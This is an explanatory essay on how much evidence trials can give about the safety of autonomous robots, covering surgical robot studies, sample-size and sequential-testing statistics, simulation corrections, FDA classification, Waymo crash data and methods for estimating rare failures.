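The trial covered the middle part of the operation. In Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025), Axel Krieger, who leads the research, says the robot puts three clips on the artery and three on the bile duct, then cuts between the clips. The robot did not separate the gallbladder from the liver. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a news summary, reports that the robot completed all 17 steps on every organ. People loaded new clips and changed the tools, as a surgical nurse would.

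Counting 17 steps on each of eight organs as 136 successes doesn't tighten the bound on the failure rate for whole operations. The bound for 136 clean runs is 2.2% per step. A robot that failed 2.2% of its steps, independently of one another, would fail in 31% of 17-step operations.

The robot also made mistakes and recovered from them, about six times per operation according to ZME Science. Videos on the project page for *SRT-H* show the clip applier missing its target, and in one case reaching for both tubes when it should have clipped one. A trained planner converts the images into a written instruction, such as "move the right gripper away from me", and a second trained model turns the instruction into movement. To teach recovery, the team started some demonstrations from a mistake and recorded how a person corrected it.

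Under the trial's pass mark, an operation with six corrections counts the same as one with none. That's reasonable for judging whether the robot finishes the job. To judge safety, a regulator should ask for a separate count of corrections, because a robot that makes so many depends on every one succeeding. Six per operation comes to about 48 across the trial. Even if all 48 were independent and successful, the formula gives a failure rate that could still be as high as about 6% per correction.

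### Runs that count for less than one

The formula assumes independent runs, a fixed policy, and test conditions sampled from those of real use. Trials often don't fully meet any of these assumptions. For example, the gallbladders came from butchers and did not bleed or move with breathing, so more runs on them would not show how the robot handles bleeding or breathing motion.

Runs are independent if, for a given failure rate, the result of one does not help predict the result of another. Seven attempts on the same organ are unlikely to be independent, because an awkward shape makes all seven harder. *EndoRSI* (2026), a study of policies that steer an endoscope, had each policy make seven attempts on each of six pig windpipes. To account for this, it treated the windpipes as the independent units and the attempts as repetitions.

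A standard formula shows how much this matters. If n runs come in groups of m, they are worth roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent runs, where ρ measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 for no more alike than results from different groups to 1 for identical. Four of the policies and controllers in *EndoRSI* made 42 attempts each across the six windpipes. If one of them succeeded every time, the bound would be 6.9% with ρ = 0, about 25% with ρ = 0.5, and 39% with ρ = 1. For the same reason, a laundry robot that makes 1,000 runs in one flat has not shown much about flats.

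The assumption of a fixed policy fails if the maker retrains the robot halfway through the trial, which leaves two short trials of two different robots. A less obvious problem arises when a maker tries many versions and submits the one with the best record. If 20 versions each succeed 70% of the time and each makes eight runs, the chance that at least one succeeds in all eight is about 70%.

The remedy is to choose the version first and then test it in new trials. Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, did this with a robot that removes the appendix. They compared 31 designs in a simulator with 16 runs each, retrained the winning design on recordings of a surgeon operating on four live rabbits, and tested the result on four other rabbits. They chose the design by its simulated runs rather than its error on recorded demonstrations,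 because designs with lower error tended to behave less safely. Cowling similarly found that the ball-placing policy with the lowest error almost never succeeded.

### What it costs to compare two robots

Regulators often have to make comparisons, such as whether a robot does as well as a surgeon or whether a new version is better than the old one. Comparisons need many more runs than testing one robot on its own, because chance affects both results and the difference between them may be small.

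For success rates p₁ and p₂ with average p̄, the number of runs each robot needs is

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of declaring a difference between equal robots to 5%. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, or an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. Two robots that succeed 90% and 95% of the time must each make about 435 runs for the trial to separate them. At ten minutes per run, the 870 runs would take 145 hours. Separating 70% from 90% would take only about 62 runs per robot, because the formula divides by the square of the difference.

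Robot researchers usually do far fewer runs. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) report in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* that 10 to 60 runs per setting is typical, because people have to reset the scene each time and large models run slowly. With 50 runs per robot, a trial would detect the difference between 90% and 95% success only about 15% of the time. A maker who reports "no significant difference" from the older robot after such a trial has given little evidence that the two perform equally well.

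### Stopping a trial early

Stopping after 20 runs instead of 435 saves work when one robot is obviously better. But a tester who keeps checking an ordinary statistical test, and stops as soon as it shows a significant difference, will be wrong more often than planned. Checking five times at even intervals raises the risk of a false positive from 5% to about 14%. Adding more runs after a disappointing result causes the same problem.

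Sequential tests allow repeated checks without raising the risk. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, describe one called N-SCORE. It keeps a running evidence score, X, which starts at 1. The tester runs the new policy and the old one once each, gives each run a mark from 0 to 1, and multiplies X by

1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀)

Here r₁ is the new policy's mark, r₀ is the old policy's mark, and ξ is a number between 0 and 1 that the method sets using earlier runs only. The method resembles a series of bets on the new policy, with ξ as the stake. If the new policy is no better than the old one, X does not grow on average, whatever the stake. A theorem by the mathematician Jean Ville then implies that the chance of X ever reaching 20 is at most one in 20. The tester can therefore check X after every pair of runs, stop when it reaches 20 and declare the new policy better,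 with at most a 5% risk of a false positive.

With ξ fixed at 0.5 and each trial marked pass or fail, X grows by half when only the new policy succeeds, halves when only the old one does, and otherwise stays the same. Eight wins for the new policy without a loss bring X to about 26, which is enough to stop.

The saving depends on how different the robots are. Two that are nearly equal will probably use up the whole budget without a decision, which is still a valid result. *Beyond Binary Success* stresses that such tests rely on independent runs under the same conditions, so careful statistics can't correct for a change partway through the trial, such as a moved lamp.

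A maker comparing several policies needs a further correction, because each comparison adds another chance of a false positive. Four policies make six pairs, and the simplest correction divides the 5% allowance for error equally among them, so each pair is tested at 0.83%. *AnyRank* (2026) proposes a less wasteful method for ranking policies, which shifts the allowance between comparisons as the trial goes on.

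### A large manipulation study

The Toyota Research Institute ran one of the more careful trials of household-style tasks, reported in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues, 2025). One comparison tested a policy trained on many tasks, then trained further on the test task, against a policy trained on the test task alone. On real robots, each policy made 50 runs at each of five long tasks, 500 runs in all. In simulation, each made 200 runs at each of five other tasks, 2,000 in all.

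Snyder, Badithela and colleagues reanalysed these results to see when a sequential test could have stopped. They scored the runs first as success or failure and then with partial credit, which divided each task into equally weighted parts. For the real robots, the number of runs per policy before a decision was:

| Task | Success or failure (STEP test) | Partial credit (N-SCORE test) |
|---|---|---|
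| Bicycle rotor | No decision after 50 | No decision after 50 |
| Cut apple | No decision after 50 | 29 |
| Clean litter | No decision after 50 | 36 |
| Clear counter | 23 | 16 |
| Set up breakfast | 15 | 12 |

STEP, the earlier test from *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, can only use results recorded as success or failure. It would have saved a quarter of the 500 real runs, while scoring with partial credit would have saved about 43%. In simulation, partial credit saved 70% of the runs.

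Fifty runs per policy is a large number for this field. But when runs were scored only as success or failure, that was enough to show a difference between the two policies on only two of the five real tasks.

Partial credit is good for finding out which policy is more capable, but it would often be the wrong measure for certification. A surgeon who places five clips correctly and the sixth on the wrong duct would get five-sixths of the credit for an unsafe operation. A regulator could use a graded score for safety if it measured something like force on tissue or distance from a vessel, and if there were good evidence that those measures predict injury.

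### Adding simulated runs

Simulated runs are cheap, but a simulator's mistakes don't shrink as the number of runs grows. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use a small number of real runs to measure those mistakes and correct for them. Their method, SureSim, works as follows:

1. Draw a large number of scenes from the conditions of interest and run the policy on all of them in simulation.
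2. Pick some of the scenes at random, set them up in reality and run the real robot on them.
3. Calculate the average difference between the real and simulated results on those paired scenes.
4. Add that difference to the average of all the simulated runs.

Suppose the policy succeeds in 90% of 1,000 simulated runs. On 50 paired scenes, it succeeds 88% of the time in simulation and 80% in reality. The correction is −8 percentage points, so the estimate for the real robot is 82%. SureSim then calculates a confidence interval that allows for chance in both the simulated average and the correction.

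The method saves real runs only if the simulated robot tends to succeed and fail on the same scenes as the real one. In the simplest version, with very many simulated runs and real and simulated results that vary equally, the correlation between the two must exceed one half. Below that, the correction is so noisy that the tester would do better to ignore the simulator. Badithela and colleagues saved 20–25% of their real runs with two kinds of policy, but also give an example where the simulator differed too much from reality to help.

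That is a modest saving, and surgery may be a harder case. Shahid, Fatima and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, found seven studies that tested surgical policies both in simulation and on real robots. Success rates on the real robots ranged from 10 percentage points higher than in simulation to 50 points lower.

A newer type of simulator is a trained model that generates video of what would happen next. It can produce physically impossible events. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025) uses this type of simulator to evaluate surgical policies, and in its gallbladder tasks it sensibly counts a run as a failure if a physical anomaly affects the outcome.

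The number of real runs still limits what the trials can show about rare injuries. If 50 scenes are run both in simulation and in reality, and no injury occurs in either, the correction to the simulator's estimate is zero. But those 50 real runs are also consistent with the robot injuring someone in up to 6% of scenes where the simulator shows no injury.

### How robot trials compare with drug trials

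Medical researchers have long tested treatments whose effects vary from person to person. In a typical drug trial, they assign patients at random to the new drug or a control group, keep patients and doctors from knowing who got which, and choose in advance the outcome they will measure. Robot trials could use most of these methods, and in some respects they are easier to run.

Drug researchers randomise because patients differ in ways that nobody can measure. A robot tester can also give two policies the same starting scene, which a doctor can't do with two drugs and one patient. The order of the runs can still affect the results, because light changes during the day and objects wear out. In its first set of trials, *EndoRSI* ran each policy in a block, so any change in conditions over time could have favoured one of them. The second set mixed runs of the different policies.

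Trials are harder to repeat in surgery because the same duct can't be cut twice. To compare SRT-H with a surgeon on the same organs, the researchers modified the instruments so that they made the motions of clipping and cutting without doing either. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, the robot moved less than the surgeon, and more smoothly, but was nearly 41% slower. Krieger told Science Friday that the team deliberately ran it slowly so that someone could step in.

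This comparison provides a small control, with a single surgeon. A success rate is hard to judge without a control. If competent surgeons would also succeed on all eight organs, the trial can't show that the robot is better, and it is too short to show that the robot is about as good. *EndoRSI* included a conventional controller and two people steering the endoscope by hand, one experienced and one a novice. With only one person of each kind, the study can't separate the effect of experience from the habits of those two people.

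Blinding in a robot trial guards against the expectations of the people running it, since a policy has no expectations of its own that could cause a placebo effect. These people decide whether a towel lies in exactly the right place and whether a half-closed clip is a pass. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) describes how the RoboArena project addresses this with double-blind comparisons, in which evaluators judge policies without knowing which is which. A surgeon who stands ready to take over will usually know that a robot is operating, but a second surgeon could score the video or examine the tissue without knowing whether a robot or a person operated.

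Robot research is probably weakest on endpoints, the outcomes that decide whether a run passes. Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, complain that papers commonly give a success rate with little or no information on the number of runs, the starting conditions or the criteria for success. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* shows that precise criteria are possible. To pass its first clipping task, the robot must close the applier around the correct tube, and the clip must stay on the tube when the applier opens.

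In the rabbit trial, the bound on the failure rate depends on how researchers count a stopped attempt. The robot completed the appendix removal in three of four animals, and its controller stopped the fourth attempt. If the stop counts as a failure, the bound is 75%. If researchers count it as a safety function working as intended and leave that animal out, the bound is 63%. Either choice is defensible for some purpose, but researchers have to make it before they see the result. Even a clear endpoint may be only a proxy for what matters to patients. A clip that looks secure on the day could leak bile a week later, and a test on an organ on a bench can't detect that.

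A surgical robot's success also depends on who supervises it, whereas a drug works much the same whoever gives it. The rabbit trial tested a policy and a surgeon together, because the surgeon told the policy which phase of the operation it was in. The model meant to recognise the phases had stopped working with the endoscope used on live animals.

Surgeons also improve with practice. Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery*, cite a heart valve repair in which success changes noticeably after about 50 cases and results are still improving at 200. A trial with one expert supervisor may therefore be a poor guide to results at a hospital where the supervisor is new. To find out how the robot performs with different supervisors, the maker would have to recruit many surgeons and group the operations by surgeon, like the attempts on one windpipe.

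### What the FDA has asked of surgical robots

The US Food and Drug Administration doesn't require a trial like this for every surgical robot. It sorts devices into three classes by risk. *At the cutting edge* (Khanna, Raison and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the surgical robots the agency has licensed in the past decade are in class II, for moderate risk.

A class II device usually reaches the market through clearance, which requires the manufacturer to show that it is equivalent to an older device. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise new kinds of questions about safety or effectiveness. The evidence comes mainly from engineering tests and, for surgical robots, often includes operations on animals or cadavers. Most clearances involve no clinical trial, although the FDA can ask for one.

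If there is no suitable older device, the maker of a moderate-risk product can apply for De Novo classification and provide evidence about the device itself. AquaBeam, a robot that removes prostate tissue with a jet of water, took this route in 2017, after its maker had tested it against the standard operation in a randomised, double-blind trial with 181 patients. So surgical robots can be tested the way drugs are, at least when the alternative is an established operation and patients can't tell which procedure they had.

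Researchers rate a surgical robot's autonomy from level 0 (none) to level 5 (full). At level 1, the robot assists a surgeon who stays in control. At level 2, it performs some tasks by itself, and at level 3, it carries out a procedure from a plan the surgeon has set. A level 4 robot would make most decisions while a surgeon watched.

Shahid and colleagues cite a review of 49 surgical robots that the FDA cleared between 2015 and 2023. In that review, 86% (42 robots) were at level 1 and 6% (three robots) were at level 3. Khanna and colleagues, drawing on a similar review, count four at level 2. None was at level 4 or 5. The three at level 3 are the iSR'obot Mona Lisa 2.0, which takes prostate biopsies; the TSolution One, which cuts bone for joint replacements; and the ARTAS iX, which harvests hair for transplants.

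Experts can place the same robot at different levels of the scale. Khanna and colleagues give AquaBeam as an example of level 3, while Shahid and colleagues put it at level 2, though both describe a machine that removes tissue within limits the surgeon has drawn. A regulator would therefore be unwise to base the amount of evidence it requires on the level alone.

Robots that follow a surgeon's plan are also easier to test than learned policies that make their own decisions. An engineer can measure a cut through bone to check how closely the saw followed the planned line. ZME Science puts SRT-H at level 4, because the policy itself identifies the artery and decides where each clip goes. Shahid and colleagues reviewed 220 studies of learning methods for surgical robots and found no report of a reinforcement-learning policy operating autonomously inside a human patient.

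A maker might still try to get a system like SRT-H cleared as equivalent to the da Vinci, since it uses the same arms. Millions of da Vinci operations are good evidence that those arms are accurate and rarely break. But surgeons made the decisions in those operations, so the record can't show how often a policy would clip the wrong tube. Having a model make the decisions instead seems to be the sort of difference that raises new questions about safety.

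Khanna and colleagues suggest that more autonomous robots may belong in class III, the high-risk class, where they would generally need approval instead of clearance. They also want regulators to specify common measures for evaluating such robots and a clear route to clinical trials that focus on patient outcomes. Krieger's team plans to test its robot on live pigs before designing a first study in people.

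## Why trials cannot rule out rare failures

A trial of a few hundred runs can show that a laundry robot seldom drops a shirt. It can't show that the robot almost never breaks someone's fingers, because a regulator would want that to happen far less often than once in a few hundred runs. The reasoning is short:

1. Serious injuries must be very rare.
2. To show that they happen at a rate below r, the robot has to run for about 3/r without causing one.
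3. For the rates that matter, a maker can't get that much exposure before sale.

If all of this is true, no maker can show by trials alone that its robot is safe enough to sell. The robot may be safe enough, but the trial results would look the same if it were ten or a hundred times too dangerous.

### The sums for a household robot

If a regulator allowed one serious injury per million hours of use, a million laundry robots working two hours a day would run for 730 million hours a year and could seriously injure 730 people in that time without exceeding the limit. Airliners are usually held to a much stricter requirement. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives it as fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours, which still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft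 over 30 years.

Some robots could reasonably be allowed a higher failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini mention robotic surgery, where people fail fairly often and a moderately dependable robot might reduce the risk. If surgeons seriously injured one patient in 200, a robot that performed 600 operations without a serious injury would have been shown to be no worse. The argument that trials cannot rule out rare failures is much stronger for a robot that does a safe chore, like folding laundry, an enormous number of times.

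The 3/n bound for runs without a failure also applies to hours. To show with 95% confidence that robots injure people less than r times per hour, a maker needs about 3/r hours of operation without an injury. For a rate of one injury per million hours, that is about 3 million hours. The test could be done in 125 days with 1,000 robots running day and night, or in a little over four years if each robot worked a more realistic two hours a day. The laundry robot's training data came from about 1,500 hours of recorded demonstrations, so the test would take 2,000 times as many hours.

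Many robots that meet the injury limit would fail the test. A robot with half the permitted injury rate would cause 1.5 injuries on average in 3 million hours, and would have only a 22% chance of causing none. A robot with a tenth of the permitted rate would have a 74% chance. After one injury, the maker would have to extend the test to about 4.7 million hours in total, with no further injuries.

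The third premise is the easiest to attack, at least at this limit, because a big company could pay for 1,000 robots and 125 days. But the robots would have to spend those days in ordinary homes, with children around and people's hands in the laundry basket, or we would learn little from the trial about ordinary use. A thousand households would then have lived with a robot that nobody had shown to be safe, which is more or less what approval before sale is supposed to prevent. Employees in a mock flat could replace the families, but they would probably be much more careful around the robot than a toddler would. Retraining the policy partway through would also restart the count of hours.

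### Where the argument comes from

Butler and Finelli (1993) worked this out for ordinary software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a control system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. On average, such a system would run for 10 billion hours before failing, which means a tester would wait over a million years to see one failure with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

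Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also looked at ways to avoid the wait, such as extrapolating from a program's past improvement. In an earlier experiment, programmers had fixed a program each time it failed. Its failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. The trend Butler and Finelli fitted to these figures reached the required reliability after 23 fixes. But even if that trend held, the program would have to run for about 340,000 years to reveal the last of those faults.

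Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because testing finds the faults that cause frequent failures early, so each later fix removes a smaller fault that took longer to find. When one command and control system under test failed for the 40th time, its total running time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. At the 130th failure, it was 70 times the updated estimate. The corrections that improved the laundry robot's folding probably also dealt with its common mistakes first, so the improvement is a poor guide to how often the robot still does something rare and dangerous.

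A maker might also try to avoid a long test through redundancy. Suppose a robot has three separate programs that detect hands and takes a majority vote. If each program fails once in a million images and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion. The maker could then test each program just enough to establish its own failure rate and calculate the combined rate by multiplying. Butler and Finelli objected that confirming the independence would take as long a test as the one the maker hoped to avoid. They cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who had 27 versions of one program written separately and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independent programs would have. Three hand detectors trained on similar photographs would very likely all miss the same hand in a rubber glove.

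Littlewood and Strigini put the problem in terms of belief. Someone who starts with no opinion about a system, and then watches it run for t₀ hours without failing, should give it this chance of surviving another t hours:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A robot that has run for 3,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running another 3,000 without failing, and a 0.3% chance of running another million. An observer can be more confident than this only if they were already confident before the trial. For example, to conclude from a 1,000-hour test that a robot has an even chance of surviving a million hours, an observer must have been almost convinced of this before the test began.

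People often cite that paper for a fixed limit on what testing can show, but Littlewood and Strigini (2011) said in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that they had never proposed one. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing is feasible. They thought the paper's basic message still held, and standards bodies seem to accept it. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, the main international standard for safety-related electronics and software, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level, while recognising that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

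The best-known version of the argument is about cars. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in a report for the research organisation RAND, started from the 32,719 people who died on American roads in 2013, when Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles. The trade article *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives the resulting rate as 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a driverless car had that rate, its chance of covering n miles without a death would be (1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

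n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to establish only that they were no deadlier than the average human driver. Paddock told Automotive Fleet that the most any developer had logged at the time was about 1.3 million miles.

### What driverless cars have accumulated since

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, just short of the RAND figure of 275 million. Its total three months earlier was a little over 220 million, according to Waymo (2026). At that pace, it would have passed the RAND figure in the first half of July.

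The exposure that looked out of reach in 2016 now exists, and almost all of it came from carrying passengers after regulators had allowed the cars on the road without drivers. It shows what a regulator can learn after sale, but it doesn't refute the claim that such exposure is unavailable beforehand.

Waymo compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with those human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It reports about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 for human drivers. It also reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury, and 82% fewer in which an airbag opened in any vehicle.

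Outside checks have found similar results. Waymo's researchers published an earlier comparison, covering 56.7 million miles, in a peer-reviewed journal. It found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 96% fewer intersection crashes, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, did its own study of about 50 million driverless miles. It found 68% fewer crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. In Austin, the crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, but the sample was small.

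Waymo's figures by crash type show where the evidence is good enough to draw a conclusion:

| Type of crash | Airbag crashes at human rates | Waymo | Injury crashes at human rates | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 241 | 12 | 404 | 15 |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 23 | 3 | 68 | 12 |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 57 | 34 | 169 | 88 |
| Single vehicle | 54 | 0 | 72 | 2 |
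| Secondary crash, following an earlier one | 30 | 19 (not significant) | 55 | 23 |
| Head-on | 13 | 9 (not significant) | no separate figure | no separate figure |
| Pedestrian | no separate figure | no separate figure | 93 | 7 |
| Cyclist | no separate figure | no separate figure | 65 | 9 |
| Motorcycle | no separate figure | no separate figure | 43 | 8 |

The differences at intersections and with pedestrians are far too large to be due to chance. Front-to-rear crashes fell by much less, perhaps because a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind. The difference in head-on crashes, nine against thirteen, could easily be due to chance, and these crashes are among the most likely to kill.

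Waymo has driven too few miles to detect a significant difference in deaths, so it doesn't report them separately. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over the same mileage, though this comparison is rough because the national figure includes freeways and country roads. Showing that a fleet matches the national rate would take 275 million miles with no deaths, about 435 million with one death, and about 578 million with two.

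The comparison also depends on the human baseline. In the 2025 mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman warned against comparing low-risk driving with human averages that include high-risk driving. Waymo partly avoids this by leaving out freeways and giving more weight to human crashes in the parts of each city where its taxis drive most. It can't adjust for the time of day, because the data on human mileage are annual averages. Its cities also get little snow.

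A bigger problem for certification is that the 271.3 million miles cover many software releases. Waymo pools the releases because each one alone would have too few crashes to analyse. Pooling is a sensible way to find out whether the service has made the roads safer, but it provides less evidence about the next release, which starts with no miles.

### Starting from what the maker already knows

By the time a robot goes into homes, its maker has evidence from hazard analysis, simulation and component tests as well as from hours of operation. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contributor to the same mailing list described later work on the RAND problem that takes this other evidence into account. The contributor and several colleagues asked how much driving can add to what a maker could already claim.

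Conservative Bayesian inference can do this without assuming more than the analyst knows. It needs only a statement such as "we are 90% confident that the rate is no higher than one per ten million hours", whereas an ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a complete curve showing how plausible each possible injury rate is. The analyst considers every curve that fits the statement and uses the least favourable one.

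Let c be the confidence at the start, g the rate that the maker is confident of having achieved, r the regulator's limit, and T the hours without an injury. A robot that injures people at a constant rate r has a chance e^(−rT) of causing no injury in T hours. The lowest confidence that the robot meets the limit is then

c·e^(−gT) / [c·e^(−gT) + (1 − c)·e^(−rT)]

The least favourable curve places all the remaining probability, 1 − c, just above the limit, where it is hardest to tell a robot that is too dangerous from an acceptable one.

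With c at 90%, g at one injury per ten million hours and r at one per million, the maker needs about 830,000 clean hours to reach 95% confidence, far fewer than 3 million. But most of that confidence was there at the start. After 10,000 clean hours, which is already a lot of testing, confidence has risen only from 90% to 90.1%.

The extra assumption is that the initial 90% confidence was justified, and the method is conservative about everything else. If the initial confidence should have been 50%, then after the same 830,000 hours the regulator would be 95% confident that the robot met the limit when the evidence supported only 68%.

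A maker could try to support that number with its record. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and nobody had a prior opinion about its success rate, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). To reach 90%, the maker needs eight earlier robots, each shown to injure people no more than once in ten million hours. Showing that for a single robot takes about 30 million hours without an injury. The robots must also be similar enough for the earlier results to apply to the new one, and there is no accepted way to measure similarity between two trained policies.

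In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini suggested that good engineering practice is better evidence for a different claim, that the software contains no faults. This could help with a supervisor simple enough to check line by line. It seems hopeless for the folding policy, since nobody expects its five billion trained weights to be free of mistakes.

### Counting near misses

Near misses are more common than injuries, so a trial can count them. Suppose the laundry robot's gripper starts to close on a hand and opens again 50 times in 10,000 hours, or once every 200 hours. If one such event in 5,000 ends in a serious injury, the robot seriously injures someone once per million hours on average. The maker appears to have estimated the injury rate with a three-hundredth of the exposure that a trial counting only injuries would need.

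Estimating the injury rate from near misses depends on the assumed ratio of one injury per 5,000 near misses. To show by testing that the ratio is no higher, the maker would need about 15,000 near misses without an injury. At one near miss every 200 hours, that would take 3 million hours. Counting near misses therefore doesn't shorten the trials unless the maker takes the ratio from another source, such as data on older robots or on accidents between people and conventional machines.

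The ratio of serious crashes to injury crashes among human drivers can be badly wrong for a self-driving car, as Waymo's figures show. Over the same mileage, human drivers would have had about 1,024 injury crashes, 58 of them serious, or one in 18. Waymo's cars had about 183 injury crashes, three of them serious, or one in 61. Applying the human ratio to Waymo's injury crashes would have predicted about ten serious crashes instead of three.

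This error happened to be on the safe side, but others might not be. A robot that slows down whenever it recognises a hand would have few near misses, so a borrowed ratio would make it look very safe. Its serious injuries would come from hands it didn't recognise. If the robot's own software counts the near misses, it might never record the ones involving those hands. Retraining can make this worse, because training the policy to have fewer near misses may reduce them without reducing injuries.

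Near misses are worth collecting because they show engineers what to fix. But they support a claim about the injury rate only if injuries arise in the same way as near misses and in a known proportion to them. Some harms may have no near misses to count. For example, a robot could give a resident the wrong pills while moving smoothly, and it might do so only once.

### Making dangerous situations common

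A simulator can make a rare situation happen as often as the tester likes. Importance sampling is the standard way to do this and still get an estimate of the real failure rate. The tester draws situations from a distribution with too many dangerous ones, then gives each failure a weight that corrects for the exaggeration:

estimated rate = (1/N) × Σ I(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/s(xᵢ)

Here N is the number of simulated runs and xᵢ is the situation in run i. I(xᵢ) is 1 if the run ends in an injury and 0 if it doesn't. p(xᵢ) is how likely the situation is in real use, and s(xᵢ) is how likely the tester makes it in simulation.

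Suppose someone has a hand in the basket in one of every 10,000 real runs, and the robot injures the hand in 1% of those runs. The true rate is then one injury per million runs, so a tester who simulated ordinary use would need 50 million runs to see about 50 injuries.

With importance sampling, the tester puts a hand in the basket in half of the runs. In 10,000 runs, about 5,000 have a hand and about 50 end in an injury. Each injury gets a weight of (1/10,000) ÷ (1/2), which is 1/5,000. The estimate is therefore

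50 × (1/5,000) / 10,000 = 1 per million runs

A count of 50 has a standard error of about 14%, so the tester learns as much from 10,000 runs as from 50 million ordinary ones.

The same idea works to some extent without a simulator. The maker could put a dummy hand in a real basket 299 times. If the robot never hurt it, the injury rate in that situation would be below 1% at 95% confidence. Multiplying by the situation's frequency, one in 10,000 runs, gives a bound of one injury per million runs. This is probably the best answer to the exposure argument, and it's a strong one for a hazard that somebody has thought of, but the bound covers only hands in baskets.

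To use importance sampling, the tester must know how common each situation is. If the tester assumes that people put their hands in the basket in one run out of 10,000, but they do it in one out of 1,000, the estimate is ten times too low. Large recordings exist of how people drive, but nobody has anything comparable for how families behave around a laundry basket.

The tester also has to choose the right situations to make more common in the simulation. Suppose the robot also injures someone in one of every 100,000 runs with no hand in the basket, perhaps by swinging a sleeve with a heavy zip. The true rate is then about 11 per million. But only 5,000 of the simulated runs have no hand, so there is a 95% chance that none of them produces this kind of injury and the tester still reports about one per million with a small error bar. In the other 5% of cases, a single injury with a weight of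 2 raises the estimate to about 200 per million.

Above all, the simulator must be able to reproduce the failure. Suppose the real robot mistakes a wet hand for a wet sleeve, because both shine in the same way, and injures someone in one run out of 50,000. If the simulator draws wet skin and wet cotton differently, the simulated robot never makes the mistake. If the simulator correctly estimates one injury per million runs from all other causes, the true rate is 21 per million, which is 21 times the estimate. More simulated runs would not correct the error, and nothing in the output would reveal it to the tester.

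Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, but that the doubt then shifts to whether the test equipment and the program that checks the results are correct. A household robot simulator also needs a program to check its results. If that program counts only collisions, it will not record a failure when a robot hands over bleach instead of fabric softener.

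The same policy can perform very differently in different simulators. Kim (2026), in *ROBOGATE*, trained a version of NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6 that succeeded in 97.65% of runs in one simulator but failed in all 68 industrial scenarios in another. All seven models that Kim tried scored zero in the second simulator, while a conventional program succeeded every time, so a fault in how the models were connected to the simulator could explain the zero. Even so, a regulator who had only one of the results would have had no way to tell that anything was wrong.

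### Searching for failures

Importance sampling works well when the tester knows which situations to exaggerate. If nobody knows, a program can search for them. In adaptive stress testing, a second learning system controls the robot's surroundings in simulation. At each step it chooses a disturbance, such as a child's movement, a patch of glare or a slippery towel, and it learns by trial and error which sequences lead to an injury. It tries to maximise

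log p(x₁) + log p(x₂) + … + log p(x_T)

over sequences that end in an injury, where p(x_t) is the probability of the disturbance at step t. The sum is largest for the most likely sequence. Without it, the search would tend to return absurdities, like three children and a power cut in the same second. In practice, designers also give the search some credit for getting close to an injury, since otherwise it would have nothing to learn from until it found one.

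Suppose the search finds an injury that occurs only when a child reaches in just as glare hits the camera. If a child reaches in during one run in 1,000, glare hits the camera in one run in 20, and the two are independent, both happen in one run in 20,000, which would be alarming. The maker can fix the policy and search again.

A search that finds a failure doesn't give a failure rate, because there may be thousands of other sequences that it never tried. A search that finds nothing is even harder to interpret, because a bad search can also find nothing on an unsafe robot. To treat it as evidence of safety, a regulator has to assume that the search would have found a failure if there had been one. The maker can partly test this assumption by planting known faults in the policy and seeing how many the search finds, but planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones.

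Kim used a simpler kind of search on a conventional pick-and-place program. The first 20,000 simulated runs, split between two robot arms, covered a wide range of conditions evenly. Another 10,000 runs with one of the arms then concentrated on conditions in which it had succeeded 30–70% of the time. This shows where a robot starts to fail, which a maker could use to set limits on weight or friction. It wouldn't help much with an injury that happens once in a million runs, because the search adds no extra runs in conditions where the robot almost always succeeds.

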